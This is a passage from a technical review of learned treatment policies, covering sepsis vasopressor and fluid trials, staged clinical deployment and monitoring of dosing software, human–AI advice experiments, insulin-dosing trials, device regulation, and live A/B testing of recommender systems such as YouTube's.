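According to Europa Press' *Administrar antes un medicamento para el choque séptico no mejora la supervivencia* (2026), the trial enrolled 3,959 adults between February 2024 and July 2025, and *JAMA* published the results in October 2026. Starting vasopressin early did not improve 28-day survival or recovery, or shorten hospital stays. Slightly more patients in the early group developed cardiogenic shock, in which the heart pumps too little blood, but the investigators found no important effect on patients' outcomes. Peltan, who led the trial, concluded that doctors can safely wait to see whether a patient gets worse before starting vasopressin.

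Europa Press gives neither the death rates nor a confidence interval, and the strength of that conclusion depends on them. Peltan and colleagues planned for 2,050 patients, which would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 33.0% to 27.6%. A rough calculation suggests that, with 3,959 patients, the trial had the same chance of detecting a fall of about 4 percentage points, if death rates were as expected.

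VASSPR's planners expected 40% of patients who reached a dose of 0.1 to die. An odds ratio of 0.81 would reduce that to 35%. About three in ten patients would never reach that dose, so mortality across the whole trial would fall by about 3.5 percentage points. VASSPR therefore had a good chance of detecting a benefit as large as the one in OVISS, but could have missed it, especially if doctors often overruled the strategy.

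The trial's second most important outcome was the number of days without dialysis. OVISS had suggested an even larger benefit for this outcome than for survival, but Europa Press reports no significant differences between the groups.

#### Another association from records

Weeks after the VASSPR results, a small study of records seemed to show that the threshold matters a great deal. *Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock* (de Nadal, 2026) examined 155 patients at a hospital whose protocol called for vasopressin once norepinephrine reached 0.25 µg/kg/min. Of the patients whose care followed the protocol, 30.6% died, compared with 52.6% of the others. After adjustment, the odds ratio for death when care departed from the protocol was 2.27 (interval 1.08 to 4.85).

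The definition of following the protocol explains much of the crude gap. Of the 98 patients whose care followed it, 63 never received vasopressin because their norepinephrine dose stayed below 0.25. They counted as correctly treated because they weren't ill enough to need the drug. Of the 57 patients whose care didn't follow it, 38 had reached 0.25 and so were in more severe shock. De Nadal adjusted for organ failure and other measures of severity, but warns that confounding may remain and draws no causal conclusion. OVISS measured agreement hour by hour and adjusted more thoroughly, but severity can confound any comparison of patients by whether their care matched a rule.

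### ARISE FLUIDS: less fluid and earlier vasopressors

The AI Clinician's developers took their results as support for using vasopressors early and avoiding excess fluid. The ARISE FLUIDS trial tested such a strategy in emergency departments in Australia, New Zealand and Ireland. According to Critical Care Reviews' appraisal, the 1,000 patients still had low blood pressure after one to two litres of fluid. The trial randomly assigned half of them to have fluids stopped and vasopressors started at once if their blood pressure stayed low. The others received more fluid first and vasopressors later.

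Over the next six hours, the early-vasopressor group received a median of 500 mL of fluid, compared with 1,500 mL in the fluid group. The early-vasopressor group also started vasopressors about an hour sooner, and 86% of its patients received them, compared with 68% in the fluid group. But both groups had a median of 76 days alive and out of hospital in the first 90 days, with an interval for the difference of −2.7 to 2.7 days.

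By day 90, 16.4% of the early-vasopressor group and 14.4% of the fluid group had died, a risk ratio of 1.14 (interval 0.85 to 1.54). The trial was too small to rule out a modest effect on survival in either direction, but a halving of deaths is far outside the interval. Fewer patients in the early-vasopressor group had fluid on the lungs as a result of treatment (0.6% against 5.0%). The doctors who reported this complication knew which treatment each patient was receiving, so the size of the difference is uncertain. More of the early-vasopressor group went to intensive care, which matters where beds are scarce.

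One clinician whose comments appear on the McMaster Optimal Aging Portal suggested that the debate could now be put aside. That is reasonable for choosing between these two strategies as a general rule, but it leaves open whether each strategy is better for some patients.

### What the trials can say about the learned policies

Neither trial tested a learned policy.

| | AI Clinician | ARISE FLUIDS | OVISS | VASSPR |
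|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Records | Randomised trial | Records | Randomised trial |
| Patients | Sepsis in intensive care | Septic shock in emergency departments | Septic shock, already on norepinephrine | Septic shock, on any vasopressor |
| Basis for treatment | Patient's state, every four hours | One of two strategies, with room for judgement | Patient's state, every hour | Hospital's threshold that month |
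| Deaths | About 8% implied, 16.4% actual | 16.4% early vasopressors, 14.4% fluid first | Odds ratio 0.81 for matching care | No significant difference |

A policy that selects the right patients for a treatment can reduce deaths even when giving it to everyone does not. Suppose that starting vasopressin early lowers the risk of death by 5 percentage points in half of patients and raises it by 5 in the other half. A trial comparing early with late treatment would find no average difference. A rule that started vasopressin early only in the patients it helps would save 2.5 more patients per 100 than treating everyone early or everyone late.

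The OVISS rule recommends starting vasopressin at different norepinephrine doses in different patients. A quarter of its recommended starts come at doses below 0.08 µg/kg/min and another quarter at doses above 0.45, so some patients would start before VASSPR's lower threshold and others after its higher one. The rule depended most on the time since shock began, the SOFA score, the norepinephrine dose and lactate. Of these, Peltan and colleagues planned to compare subgroups only by a version of the SOFA score, so VASSPR's planned analyses were unlikely to find the patients whom the rule is meant to identify.

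Some earlier evidence suggests that the effect of vasopressin depends on the patient. The VASST trial compared norepinephrine alone with norepinephrine plus vasopressin. *Timing of vasoactive agents and corticosteroid initiation in septic shock* reports overall 28-day death rates of 39.3% and 35.4% respectively, which did not differ significantly. Among patients in less severe shock, *Modulation of the Vasopressin System in Distributive and Cardiogenic Shock* reports rates of 35.7% and 26.5%. But a test of whether the effect differed by severity gave p = 0.10, so the pattern could easily be due to chance.

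Still, VASSPR counts against OVISS to some extent. The OVISS rule gives vasopressin to 87% of patients, so the number it treats is much closer to that of the early strategy than the late one. If most of those patients benefited, the early group should have done better. The rule may still help by choosing the right moment for each patient, but the records provide little support for that narrower claim on its own. Of the 2,362 patients for whom both the rule and the doctors started vasopressin, only 14% received it in the hour the rule recommended.

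The comparison with ARISE FLUIDS is looser because the AI Clinician recommended doses for intensive care patients over up to three days, while the trial tested treatment during the first hours in the emergency department. The trial removes one reason to believe the AI Clinician's recommendations, which was that they agreed with a general strategy that had seemed promising, but it doesn't show that the individual recommendations are wrong.

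### A trial that would settle it

Before anyone runs a new trial, researchers could test the OVISS rule more cheaply on the VASSPR data. They could apply the rule to each patient when the vasopressor dose first reached 0.1 µg/kg/min, using only information available by then. They could then compare the early and late strategies separately among patients for whom the rule recommended vasopressin at that point and among those for whom it recommended waiting. If the rule works, early treatment should help the first group more than the second. Patients in both groups were randomly assigned to a strategy, so doctors' unrecorded reasons for choosing a treatment would not bias the comparison.

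This would test only one decision per patient. A full test needs a trial in which some patients receive care guided by the rule, with the software fixed in advance, and others receive vasopressin at a fixed threshold, such as the 0.25 that Murray and colleagues suggest. The fixed threshold is a better comparison than usual care because a rule that beat usual care might do so only by making treatment more consistent. A third group receiving usual care would show whether either approach improves on current practice.

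The main outcome should be death within 28 days or later, because the rule could improve blood pressure and norepinephrine doses without reducing deaths. The number of patients needed depends on how much of the effect estimated in OVISS is real. If 33% of patients die under the fixed threshold, a trial needs about 3,300 patients across the two main groups for an 80% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 0.81. If the true risk ratio is 0.95, as in the pooled trials of vasopressin, it needs about 25,000. If doctors follow the rule in only half the cases where it would change treatment, the effect halves and the trial needs about four times as many patients.

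In VASSPR, a hospital group enrolled nearly 4,000 patients in 18 months as part of ordinary care, so the smaller trial is feasible. FindATrial's *Early versus standard timing of vasopressin for adults with septic shock* lists a pilot at the Cleveland Clinic that uses the electronic record system to assign about 300 individual patients to early or standard vasopressin. The same software could assign patients to a learned rule, although the pilot again compares two general timings.

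## Introducing a treatment policy into patient care

Few learned treatment policies have reached patients. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 healthcare studies, of which three included prospective tests on people. These three concerned insulin dosing, deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease, and a digital programme for incontinence after prostate surgery. A hospital has to introduce a policy to patients gradually and, at each stage, check something that cannot be learned from existing records.

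### The order of the stages

Zhao describes the whole path as an evidence ladder with six rungs. The lower four are formulation (defining the decision), identification (auditing the records), estimation (estimating the policy's value) and stress testing (checking the estimate). The upper two are prospective evaluation and lifecycle evidence (evidence that the policy still works after its release). In Zhao's order, prospective work starts with replay and simulation, followed by validation at other hospitals, silent running, limited advice to clinicians, and then a controlled trial.

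Zhao sets no pass marks. The conditions below are suggestions, and a team should put numbers on them before each stage begins.

| Stage | What it tests | Go on if | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation at other hospitals | Whether the estimated gain holds for other patients, staff and record systems | The gain persists and the records there cover the recommended actions | The gain vanishes or rests on actions that are rare there |
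| Silent running | Whether live data arrive in time and the advice is sensible | Reviewers find no dangerous advice in a preset number of cases | Inputs are late or missing, or the advice swings while the patient is stable |
| Advice to a clinician who decides | What clinicians do with the advice | They catch bad advice and can cope with the extra work | Unsafe advice gets through, or staff dismiss nearly all of it |
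| Randomised trial | Whether patients do better | Patients benefit, or do as well with less work for staff | Patients are harmed, or any benefit is too small to matter |
| Routine use | Whether the benefit lasts | Doses, overrides and outcomes stay within set limits | A limit is crossed, or care has changed too much for the trial to apply |

Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, tested doctors in a mock intensive care unit, which adds a stage between testing on past records and use on the ward. As a reason for caution, they cite an alert for acute kidney injury that had performed well on old records but made patients' outcomes worse in real use. RL-DITR's developers compared their insulin system with doctors on past cases and at the bedside, then went straight to a small trial with no control group. Phone-based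 programmes can start with randomisation, because a badly timed message does little harm.

Zhao also asks researchers to state the highest rung each study has reached. *The Helicobacter pylori AI-clinician harnesses artificial intelligence* describes a policy, learned from a patient registry, for treating a stomach infection. It similarly warns that nobody should use the policy to make decisions for new patients yet.

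### Validation at other hospitals

A treatment policy's estimated gain often shrinks when researchers test it on another hospital's records. *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* presents GLUCOSE, an offline method for insulin dosing that learned from 5,228 patients. Its estimated reward was 1.29 points above the doctors' among 920 test patients, but only 0.39 points above among 649 patients in an external dataset. The policy's interval still lay above the doctors' in the external dataset, which is a reasonable result for this stage, but the smaller gain is the better guide to what a new hospital could expect.

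The team has to freeze the policy and repeat the audit at the new site before calculating anything. The new hospital may stock a drug at a different strength or measure lactate less often. It may also give so little vasopressor that its records can't support the policy's recommendations.

A policy that passes evaluation has still been tested only on records, and confounding can produce the same false gain at every hospital. The AI Clinician and the vasopressin rule both scored well on records from more than 100 outside hospitals, but the later trials of related strategies found no benefit. Zhao adds that a policy changes which states patients reach. A model that is accurate for a new hospital's current patients can therefore become less accurate once staff act on its advice.

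### Silent running

Many faults appear only during silent running, when the policy first receives live data. A lab result that is always present in the cleaned research dataset may arrive in the live feed two hours late, in a different unit, or under a new code. The team can check how often an input is missing, how often the policy recommends a dose above the safe limit, and whether its advice fluctuates while the patient's condition is stable.

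Finding no dangerous advice is more reassuring when reviewers have checked more independent cases. If they find none in 3,000 independent cases, the true rate is below 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence. Checking 3,000 hourly recommendations from 40 patients would give much weaker assurance, because recommendations for the same patient are far from independent.

Clinicians can also review the disagreements. They should write down their own decision before they see the policy's, because seeing it first may sway them. The team needs a rule for emergencies. If the silent system picks up a dangerously low glucose reading that nobody has treated, the reviewer must know in advance whom to call.

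Silent running, in which nobody follows the policy's advice, cannot show whether patients would benefit. It also never tests a sequence of the policy's own decisions. If the policy would have doubled the insulin at 2 p.m. but the nurse kept the dose unchanged, the 4 p.m. reading reflects the nurse's choice. The policy then gives advice for a situation that its own dose might have prevented, and the situations its dose would have led to never occur.

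### The clinician and the policy together

Once clinicians see the advice, patients receive whatever the clinicians decide after seeing it. Zhao calls this combination a joint human–AI policy, and it is what a hospital has to test. The simplest model assumes that clinicians follow the advice with probability *c*, whatever its quality, and otherwise do what they would have done anyway:

$$\pi_{\text{joint}}(a\mid s)=c\,\pi(a\mid s)+(1-c)\,\mu(a\mid s)$$

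Here π is the candidate policy and μ is the clinicians' practice. Under this model, the share of good decisions always falls between the clinicians' share and the policy's. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) reported a different result in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*.

#### An experiment with imperfect advice

The system finds similar past patients, estimates the risk of death under each of twelve combinations of fluid and vasopressor treatment, and recommends the one with the lowest risk. It is not strictly a reinforcement learning policy. On the records of 6,928 patients, weighted importance sampling estimated its performance at 2.97 points above the doctors' (interval 1.22 to 4.61). The gain did not hold for complicated cases. The estimate was 1.43 points below the doctors' where the reasonable treatments varied widely,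 and 2.98 below where several organ systems were abnormal. Neither figure differs clearly from zero, but both are significantly worse than the results for the remaining patients. Doctors most want help with complicated cases, so a hospital that looked only at the average would have overestimated the system's usefulness.

Sivaraman and colleagues showed 228 US critical care physicians up to six complicated cases on a screen. Five sepsis experts had rated every possible treatment. Each physician saw one type of advice but decided one case without any.

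| Advice shown | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if physicians had always followed it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Under the simple model, a single recommendation should have lowered physicians' scores below their unaided 47.1%, because the advice was worse than their own judgement. Instead they scored 56.3%. The improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.077), so the experiment doesn't establish that the advice helped. It does show that fairly poor advice doesn't necessarily reduce doctors' performance to its own level. Physicians did significantly better with one recommendation than with a list of options to avoid.

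Physicians probably used the recommendation as a starting point. They picked exactly the recommended treatment 26.8% of the time, compared with 8.0% when they hadn't seen it, and the increase was not clearly smaller when the advice was poor. When the advice was poor, they also tended to choose a treatment close to the recommended one, such as the same vasopressor dose with a little less fluid, and these choices were optimal far more often than more distant ones. Seven participants wrote that the advice made them think harder about the case, and one felt as if "someone else was watching over me judging my decision". This extra scrutiny could easily fade after a few months of daily use.

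Physicians read case descriptions on a screen, typically spending under two minutes on each, and the standard was expert opinion because no real patient received the treatment. The experiment is still a strong argument against judging a system only by the value of following its recommendations exactly, which is what off-policy evaluation normally estimates.

#### How doctors respond to unsafe advice

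Festor and colleagues, who included three of the AI Clinician's developers, tested whether doctors would catch dangerous dosing advice. Each of 38 intensive care doctors examined six simulated sepsis patients in a room with a mannequin, a working monitor, paper charts and a researcher playing the nurse. The doctors prescribed fluid and vasopressor for the next hour, saw the advice, and could then change their prescription. The researchers wrote all the advice themselves, so the results concern doctors' behaviour and not the quality of the AI Clinician. The advice was safe in four cases and a serious overdose or underdose in the other two, such as a sharp rise in vasopressor for a patient with leaky heart valves and high blood pressure. In a pilot described in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, doctors agreed with 93% of the safe and unsafe labels.

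The doctors were asked whether they would stop the dose if a machine were about to give it automatically. They said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The figure for unsafe recommendations rises to 92% if it includes doctors who asked for a senior opinion. A senior colleague would probably have rejected an unsafe dose, but the experiment didn't test that.

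A third of the advice in the simulation was unsafe, but with a good policy on a real ward the share might be 2%, or 20 of every 1,000 recommendations. If doctors there stopped advice at the same rates as in the simulation, they would stop about 17 of the 20 unsafe recommendations and let 3 through, but they would also stop about 284 safe ones. More unsafe advice could get through in practice, because people tend to check less carefully when a machine is nearly always right. The unsafe doses in the simulation were also extreme and the doctors were not in a hurry, so a subtler error on a busy night would be harder to spot.

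In one experiment, doctors whose eye trackers worked looked at the advice screen more when the advice was unsafe, but they spent no more time on the system's explanations and did not go back to the chart or monitor to investigate. Hospitals should therefore not rely on explanations to expose a bad recommendation. A nurse also tried three times to change each doctor's decision about unsafe advice, and two of the 38 doctors, both junior, switched from stopping the dose to accepting it. Junior doctors asked for senior help much more often than senior doctors did (70% against 28%), so junior staff who use such a system need a senior colleague available.

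### What prospective trials have found

#### RL-DITR

RL-DITR, which doses insulin for type 2 diabetes, is the best-documented case of a policy learned from hospital records and then tried on patients. Wang, Liu and colleagues trained it on 119,941 treatment days from 12,981 patients in Shanghai (*Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, 2023). One network learned to predict how a patient's glucose would respond to insulin. A second learned a dosing policy, partly by trial and error on the first network's predictions and partly by imitating doctors. The imitation kept its doses within the range doctors normally use.

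The team then tested the policy in four steps. In 40 past cases, its doses differed from an expert panel's by 1.18 units on average, compared with 1.46 for junior doctors, 1.27 for intermediate ones and 0.95 for senior ones. In 45 cases from another hospital, experts who didn't know which plan was which preferred the policy's plan about 65% of the time. At the bedside, endocrinologists reviewed its plans for 20 patients and on the second review would have adopted 77.5% of them. These first three steps measured how closely the policy matched expert opinion. That is a sensible safety check, but it can't show whether the policy would improve on experts.

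The fourth step was a five-day trial in 16 patients. Average glucose fell from 11.1 mmol/L on the first day to 8.6 on the last, and no patient had severe low glucose. Doctors adopted 90.2% of the recommendations. The trial suggests that supervised use was feasible and caused no obvious harm in a few patients. It had no control group, so it does not show that the policy lowered glucose. The patients had been admitted to get their glucose under control, and most would have improved with ordinary care and regular meals.

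*Real-time artificial intelligence assisted insulin dosage titration system for glucose control* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar uncontrolled trial of a second insulin system from the same hospital. Glucose fell from 11.3 to 7.9 in the 23 patients. The best model used XGBoost, a supervised method that learns to predict a dose from past examples, rather than reinforcement learning.

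#### The randomised trial of insulin advice

The XGBoost system, iNCDSS, was also tested in a randomised trial. In *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025) assigned 149 patients at three Chinese hospitals to insulin doses either recommended by the system and confirmed by a doctor each morning, or chosen by senior endocrinologists. Over five days, patients' glucose was in the target range 76.4% of the time with the system and 73.6% with the endocrinologists. The interval for the difference ran from −2.7 to 8.0 percentage points. The investigators had decided beforehand to accept a loss of up to 6 points, and the lower end of the interval was within that limit, so the system met their standard for being no worse.

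This is good evidence that software can dose insulin about as well as specialists for stable patients on a diabetes ward, but it is not evidence for reinforcement learning. The two systems are easy to confuse because they share a hospital, a purpose and several researchers. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a 2026 review of randomised trials, warns that "AI-assisted" covers very different methods.

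Doctors adopted 752 of the 760 recommendations. This could mean that the recommended doses were good, that they looked like what doctors would have prescribed anyway, or that doctors had stopped checking. A trial can distinguish these explanations only if doctors record their own dose before they see the recommendation, at least for a random sample of patients.

#### Intensive care

*Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care* (Munoz, Fernandez-Araujo and Ruiz-Cacho, 2026) reports a search for every randomised trial of software meant to influence decisions about adults in intensive care. The search, which ran to November 2025, found ten trials with about 100,000 patients in total, and only five tested AI. In eight trials, the software improved some part of the process of care, such as how early staff noticed that a patient was getting worse. In two,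 it reduced deaths, and both of these tested systems that predict or warn. A warning leaves the choice of treatment to the doctor, so these results provide little evidence about whether a policy that recommends doses would help.

There are few trials partly because they are hard to run. If the same doctors treat patients with and without advice, they may learn from the advice and apply it to everyone, which hides its effect. Investigators can avoid this by randomising whole wards or months, as the VASSPR vasopressin trial did, but they then need more patients. They also have to keep the same software version for the whole trial, because otherwise nobody can tell which policy produced the result.

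### Micro-randomised trials for low-risk decisions

Investigators can randomise the same person many times when a decision recurs often and neither option does much harm. In a *micro-randomised trial* of walking suggestions, a phone might randomly send or withhold a suggestion at each of five times a day. With 100 people over six weeks, that gives 21,000 random assignments. The analyst compares people's step counts in the half-hour after each assignment, with and without a suggestion, and can check whether the effect differs by time of day or fades over the weeks.

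The phone skips moments when a message would be unsafe, such as when someone is driving. At all other moments, it saves the probability it used to decide whether to send a message. These saved probabilities make the records well suited to training an offline policy.

The design suits outcomes that appear quickly. It estimates the immediate effect of one message, given the messages that came before, so it can miss a later offset, as when a person who walks more at noon walks less in the evening. Zhao notes that the reward in such programmes is often a short-term proxy and cautions against assuming that improving it also improves long-term health. To measure long-term effects, investigators still have to assign people to a whole policy for months.

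The DIAMANTE trial, described in *Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a treatment policy into patient care for 24 weeks and compared three groups. One group received text messages chosen by reinforcement learning, another received random messages, and the third had only a step-counting app. The random group is valuable because it helps separate any benefit of learning which messages to send from any benefit of the messages themselves.

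More randomised trials have tested reinforcement learning for exercise than for hospital treatment. In *An Evaluation of the Effect of App-Based Exercise Prescription Using Reinforcement Learning*, participants were more satisfied and exercised harder in sessions chosen by reinforcement learning than in sessions chosen without it. Google researchers reported a large randomised trial of an exercise assistant in November 2026 (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning*). These trials show that investigators can test such policies properly, but good results from an exercise app are not evidence that a vasopressor policy is safe.

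### Safeguards in routine use

#### Limits and exclusions

Since doctors in the simulation let some dangerous advice through, the software needs limits that don't depend on anyone's attention. Engineers should build these as simple rules outside the learned policy. For insulin, the rules could cap the total dose and the change from the previous dose. Advice should also expire. For example, a recommended dose based on a four-hour-old glucose reading should disappear from the screen when the next reading is due.

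Clinicians should draw up the list of exclusions by working through what could go wrong. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) began their safety review of the AI Clinician by defining four clinical hazards in sepsis treatment. Starting from hazards makes it possible to test each rule with deliberately bad inputs before release.

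Zhao wants the system to behave differently when a recommendation is uncertain. If the records contain few similar patients, the software can prompt for another measurement, offer fewer options or leave the decision to the doctor. If it only displays a confidence score beside the same recommendation, a busy clinician has to work out how to respond to the uncertainty.

#### Overrides with reasons

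Clinicians must be able to reject the policy's advice in one step, with a short list of reasons to choose from and space for a note. Their reasons can reveal confounders that are missing from the old records, such as a plan to stop the patient's feeding.

A trial of mealtime insulin in Beijing planned to record how often doctors' doses differed from an algorithm's, by how much, and, when they differed, the patient's glucose over the next four hours (ISRCTN, *Artificial intelligence (AI)-powered mealtime insulin dose-assisted decision-making system*, 2023). The entry does not describe the algorithm as reinforcement learning, but the measures would suit any dosing policy. Good glucose after a doctor overrides the algorithm doesn't prove that the doctor's dose was better, because nobody can observe what the rejected dose would have done.

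#### Alarms and withdrawal

Zhao advises monitoring the actions a policy recommends, patients' outcomes overall and by group, overrides, uncertainty and data quality. Overrides can give much earlier warning than deaths. If doctors normally override 10% of 200 recommendations a week, chance alone would rarely produce more than 32 overrides instead of the usual 20, so 33 would be a reasonable threshold for an alarm and could be reached within a week. If 15% of patients usually die, a unit needs about 340 patients for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 20% with a single one-sided test at the 5% level.

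Hospitals need to plan how they will respond to alarms. If the share of missing inputs changes suddenly, the laboratory may have replaced its software, and the hospital can pause the policy's advice until engineers fix the connection. If a new sepsis guideline comes out, the hospital needs to validate the policy again. If even one serious injury is linked to the advice, the hospital should suspend it while someone investigates.

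Hospitals should be able to stop using the policy easily. A named person on every shift should have authority to switch the system off, and staff should have a written protocol for continuing the care of patients who are partway through treatment. Staff also need to practice using the protocol, because on a ward that has followed the software for two years, newer nurses may never have adjusted an insulin drip without it.

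#### Loosening oversight in steps

A hospital can relax its checks on a treatment policy as it gains experience with it. For example, if software prescribes acne treatments from a short list of creams and gels, a physician might approve every prescription before it is issued for the first 100 patients, review prescriptions after they are issued for the next 400, and then check a weekly sample.

This hypothetical schedule would suit only a low-risk treatment. If none of the first 100 patients suffered serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as 3%, and after 500 such patients it could be as high as 0.6%. Those rates may be tolerable for a skin cream but not for a vasopressor. Any such schedule should tie each step to an error rate as well as a patient count, and restore full review if errors rise.

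### How a policy changes its own training data

Once doctors follow a policy, their decisions no longer provide independent evidence about the alternatives. For example, in some patient states the loop diuretic policy always recommends the drug, while doctors had given it about a third of the time. Of 1,000 such patients, about 667 would have gone without the drug before the policy's release. If doctors follow the advice 95% of the time after release, only 50 would go without it.

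Those 50 patients will also be unusual, because a doctor who refuses the advice probably has a strong reason, such as a patient who looks dehydrated. If these patients do badly, the new records will make withholding the drug look dangerous, and a program retrained on them will recommend the drug even more strongly. Each round of retraining can strengthen the original recommendation, whether or not it was right.

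The advice can change the rest of the record too. Staff may measure lactate more often because the software prompts them to, and a missing lactate result is then no longer a sign that nobody was worried. They may also write notes that justify agreeing with the software. Zhao asks that studies specify whether recommendations alter documentation or future training data.

A hospital can record, for every decision, the software version, the advice, whether anyone saw it, the treatment given and the reason for any override. Analysts can then separate decisions made with advice from those made without it. Keeping some wards on the old protocol for a time gives analysts a comparison group. If clinicians consider two options equally good, patients consent and an ethics board approves, the software can choose between them at random and record the probability of each choice.

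### Rules on medical software and its updates

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises clinicians from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, and clinicians must be able to review the basis for its recommendations so that they don't rely mainly on the software. A neural network that turns hundreds of measurements into a vasopressor dose will have difficulty meeting the second condition, because a list of Q-values gives a doctor little to check. Without the exemption, the maker generally needs authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling the software. The FDA revised its guidance on the exemption in January 2026.

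Retraining a treatment policy might ordinarily require a new application to the FDA. Since December 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to authorise a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device. In the plan, the maker describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, and what risks they carry. Once the plan is authorised, the maker can make those changes without applying again. The FDA issued final guidance on these plans for AI software in December 2024. Annual retraining on newer records, with fixed safety tests, could fit such a plan, but moving from advice to automatic dosing would need a new application.

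The European Union's medical device regulation, which has applied since May 2021, classifies software by the harm its information could lead to. Software that informs treatment decisions is in class IIa by default, class IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious deterioration, and class III, the strictest, if it could cause death or irreversible harm. A vasopressor policy would probably fall into class III. An independent *notified body* must assess devices in all three classes, and significant changes to the software can require another assessment.

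The EU's AI Act treats AI software that needs such an assessment as high-risk and adds duties on record-keeping, human oversight and risk management. It lets a system keep learning after release without a new assessment if the maker specified the changes in advance and the original assessment covered them. The Act set August 2027 as the date these duties would start for medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date to August 2028 at the latest, and a month later it proposed changes to the medical device regulation, so developers need to check which rules are in force before they set a release date.

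## Testing and monitoring a recommendation policy on live users

Platforms can test a new policy on users much sooner than hospitals can test one on patients. But the most important effects, such as whether people still use and enjoy the app a year later, are small, slow to appear and hard to measure.

### From a small test to full release

Engineers usually start by running the policy without showing its output to users, to catch slow responses, empty pages and unsuitable items. They then use it for a small, randomly chosen share of users and keep a comparable group on the old system. Each user should stay in one group throughout, because habits formed under one system affect behaviour under the other. *RecGPT-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a two-week test at the shopping platform Taobao with 1% of traffic in each group, which limited the damage a faulty release could do.

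Before the test, the team names the measure that the policy should improve and the *guardrails*, which are measures that must not get worse. For a video app, guardrails might include the number of crashes, complaints and videos that users hide, and the share of users who return.

If the policy passes, the team expands it in steps. Kuaishou expanded its OneRec system from 5% of users to about 25% of requests, according to the *OneRec Technical Report* (2025). *TGR* (2026) describes two-week tests at Tencent, then full launches in two products, where the gains reportedly remained stable.

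A platform can check whether a gain lasts by keeping a small *holdout* group of users on the old system for months after the launch. Comparing one month's figures with the previous month's instead would mix the policy's effect with the effects of holidays, advertising and other changes to the app. However, engineers must maintain two systems during the holdout, and the users in it go without any improvement.

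Software can also return everyone to the old system automatically when a guardrail metric crosses a set limit. This works well for sudden faults, but the limits have to allow for repeated checks. If a team tests a harmless policy ten times as data accumulate, using the usual 5% threshold each time, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%. Returning to the old system doesn't undo everything, because users' histories now include the new policy's recommendations and the old system will learn from them.

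### How many users a test needs

For an 80% chance of detecting a difference *d* in a return rate *p*, at the 5% level, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{15.7\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

users. *Multi-Decoder OneRec* (2026) gives a realistic size for *d*. In a seven-day test at Kwai Brazil, a short-video service, the new system raised the number of users retained on day 7 by 0.19%. Suppose that 40% of users normally return on that day. The new rate is then 40.076%, and the test needs

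$$\frac{15.7\times 0.4\times 0.6}{0.00076^2}\approx 6.5\text{ million}$$

users in each group. Detecting a 1% rise would take only about 240,000. On an app with 400 million daily users, a 1% group has 4 million people, which is too few for the smaller change, but a 5% group has enough. Adjusting for each person's earlier activity can reduce the number. If earlier activity explains half the variation in who returns, half as many users will do.

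The same calculation applies to guardrail metrics. With 4 million users in each group, a real fall in the share of users who return, from 40% to 39.95%, would be statistically significant only about 30% of the time. After a full launch, that fall would mean 200,000 fewer people returning. A team should decide the largest loss it can accept and pass a policy only if the whole confidence interval is better than that limit, instead of passing any policy that shows no significant fall.

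Testing many measures creates the opposite problem, as with Rhee's 14 stroke rewards, because one of them may look significant by chance.

### The YouTube recommender

In a 2019 conference paper, Chen and colleagues described how one of these policies went live on YouTube. Their account is still useful because they tested each part separately. The policy was one of several programs that proposed videos, and a separate system ranked the proposals. The researchers trained the policy with REINFORCE, which raises the probability of each recorded recommendation in proportion to the reward that followed, here over the next 4 to 10 hours.

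Earlier systems chose most of the recorded videos, so training gives each one an importance weight, π/β, where π is the new policy's probability of recommending the video and β is the estimated probability under the mixture of earlier systems. A second output layer estimates β by learning to predict the recorded choices from the policy's summary of the user's history. Some earlier systems always showed their top choice, but several such systems together still produce a spread of choices that the layer can learn.

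The weight covers only the current recommendation and ignores differences in later ones. This adds some bias but avoids multiplying many ratios together. Chen and colleagues also cap each weight at e³, or about 20.

#### The top-K correction

The standard weighting trains a policy to find the single best video, but a page shows several. In a simulation with ten items, one worth 10, one worth 9 and the rest worth 1, the policy put almost all its probability on the best item. There was almost no difference in probability between the second-best item and the poor ones.

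Chen and colleagues treat a page as *K* independent draws from the policy, with duplicates removed. The probability that a video appears on the page, and the rate at which this rises with π, are

$$\alpha = 1-(1-\pi)^K, \qquad \lambda_K = \frac{\partial \alpha}{\partial \pi} = K(1-\pi)^{K-1}$$

Training multiplies each importance weight by a factor λ, which shrinks as a video's probability rises. With *K* at 16, λ is 15.8 for a video with a probability of 0.1%, 3.3 at 10% and 0.08 at 30%. A video with a probability of 30% would already appear on 99.7% of pages, so training almost stops raising its probability, which leaves room for other videos. The derivation assumes that a user responds to at most one video on the page and that a video's value doesn't depend on the videos around it.

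#### The live experiments

| Change tested | Watch time | Other result |
|---|---|---|
| Some random choice among likely videos, with training on the results | +0.07% | Only 5% of users supplied the random data |
| Importance weights | No significant change | 0.53% more videos viewed |
| Top-K correction, K = 16 | +0.85% | 0.16% fewer videos viewed |
| K = 1 instead of 16 | −0.66% | |
| K = 2 instead of 16 | −0.35% | |
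| K = 8 instead of 16 | +0.15% | |
| Cap on weights raised from e³ to e⁵ (about 148) | −0.52% | |

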